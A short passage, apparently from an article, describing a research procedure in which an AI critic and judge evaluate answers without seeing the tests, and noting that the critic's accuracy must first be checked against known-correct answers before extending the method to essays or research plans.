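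Neither the judge nor the critic saw the software tests or the hidden grids, which the researchers used only to score the verdicts, so the procedure could also be run on an essay or a research plan. But the researchers recommend first measuring whether the critic is more accurate than the judge, which requires a sample of answers known to be right or wrong. For research plans, someone would have to establish which ones are sound. Elasky and colleagues have not tested whether a critic that passes this check on code would also be more accurate than the judge on research plans.
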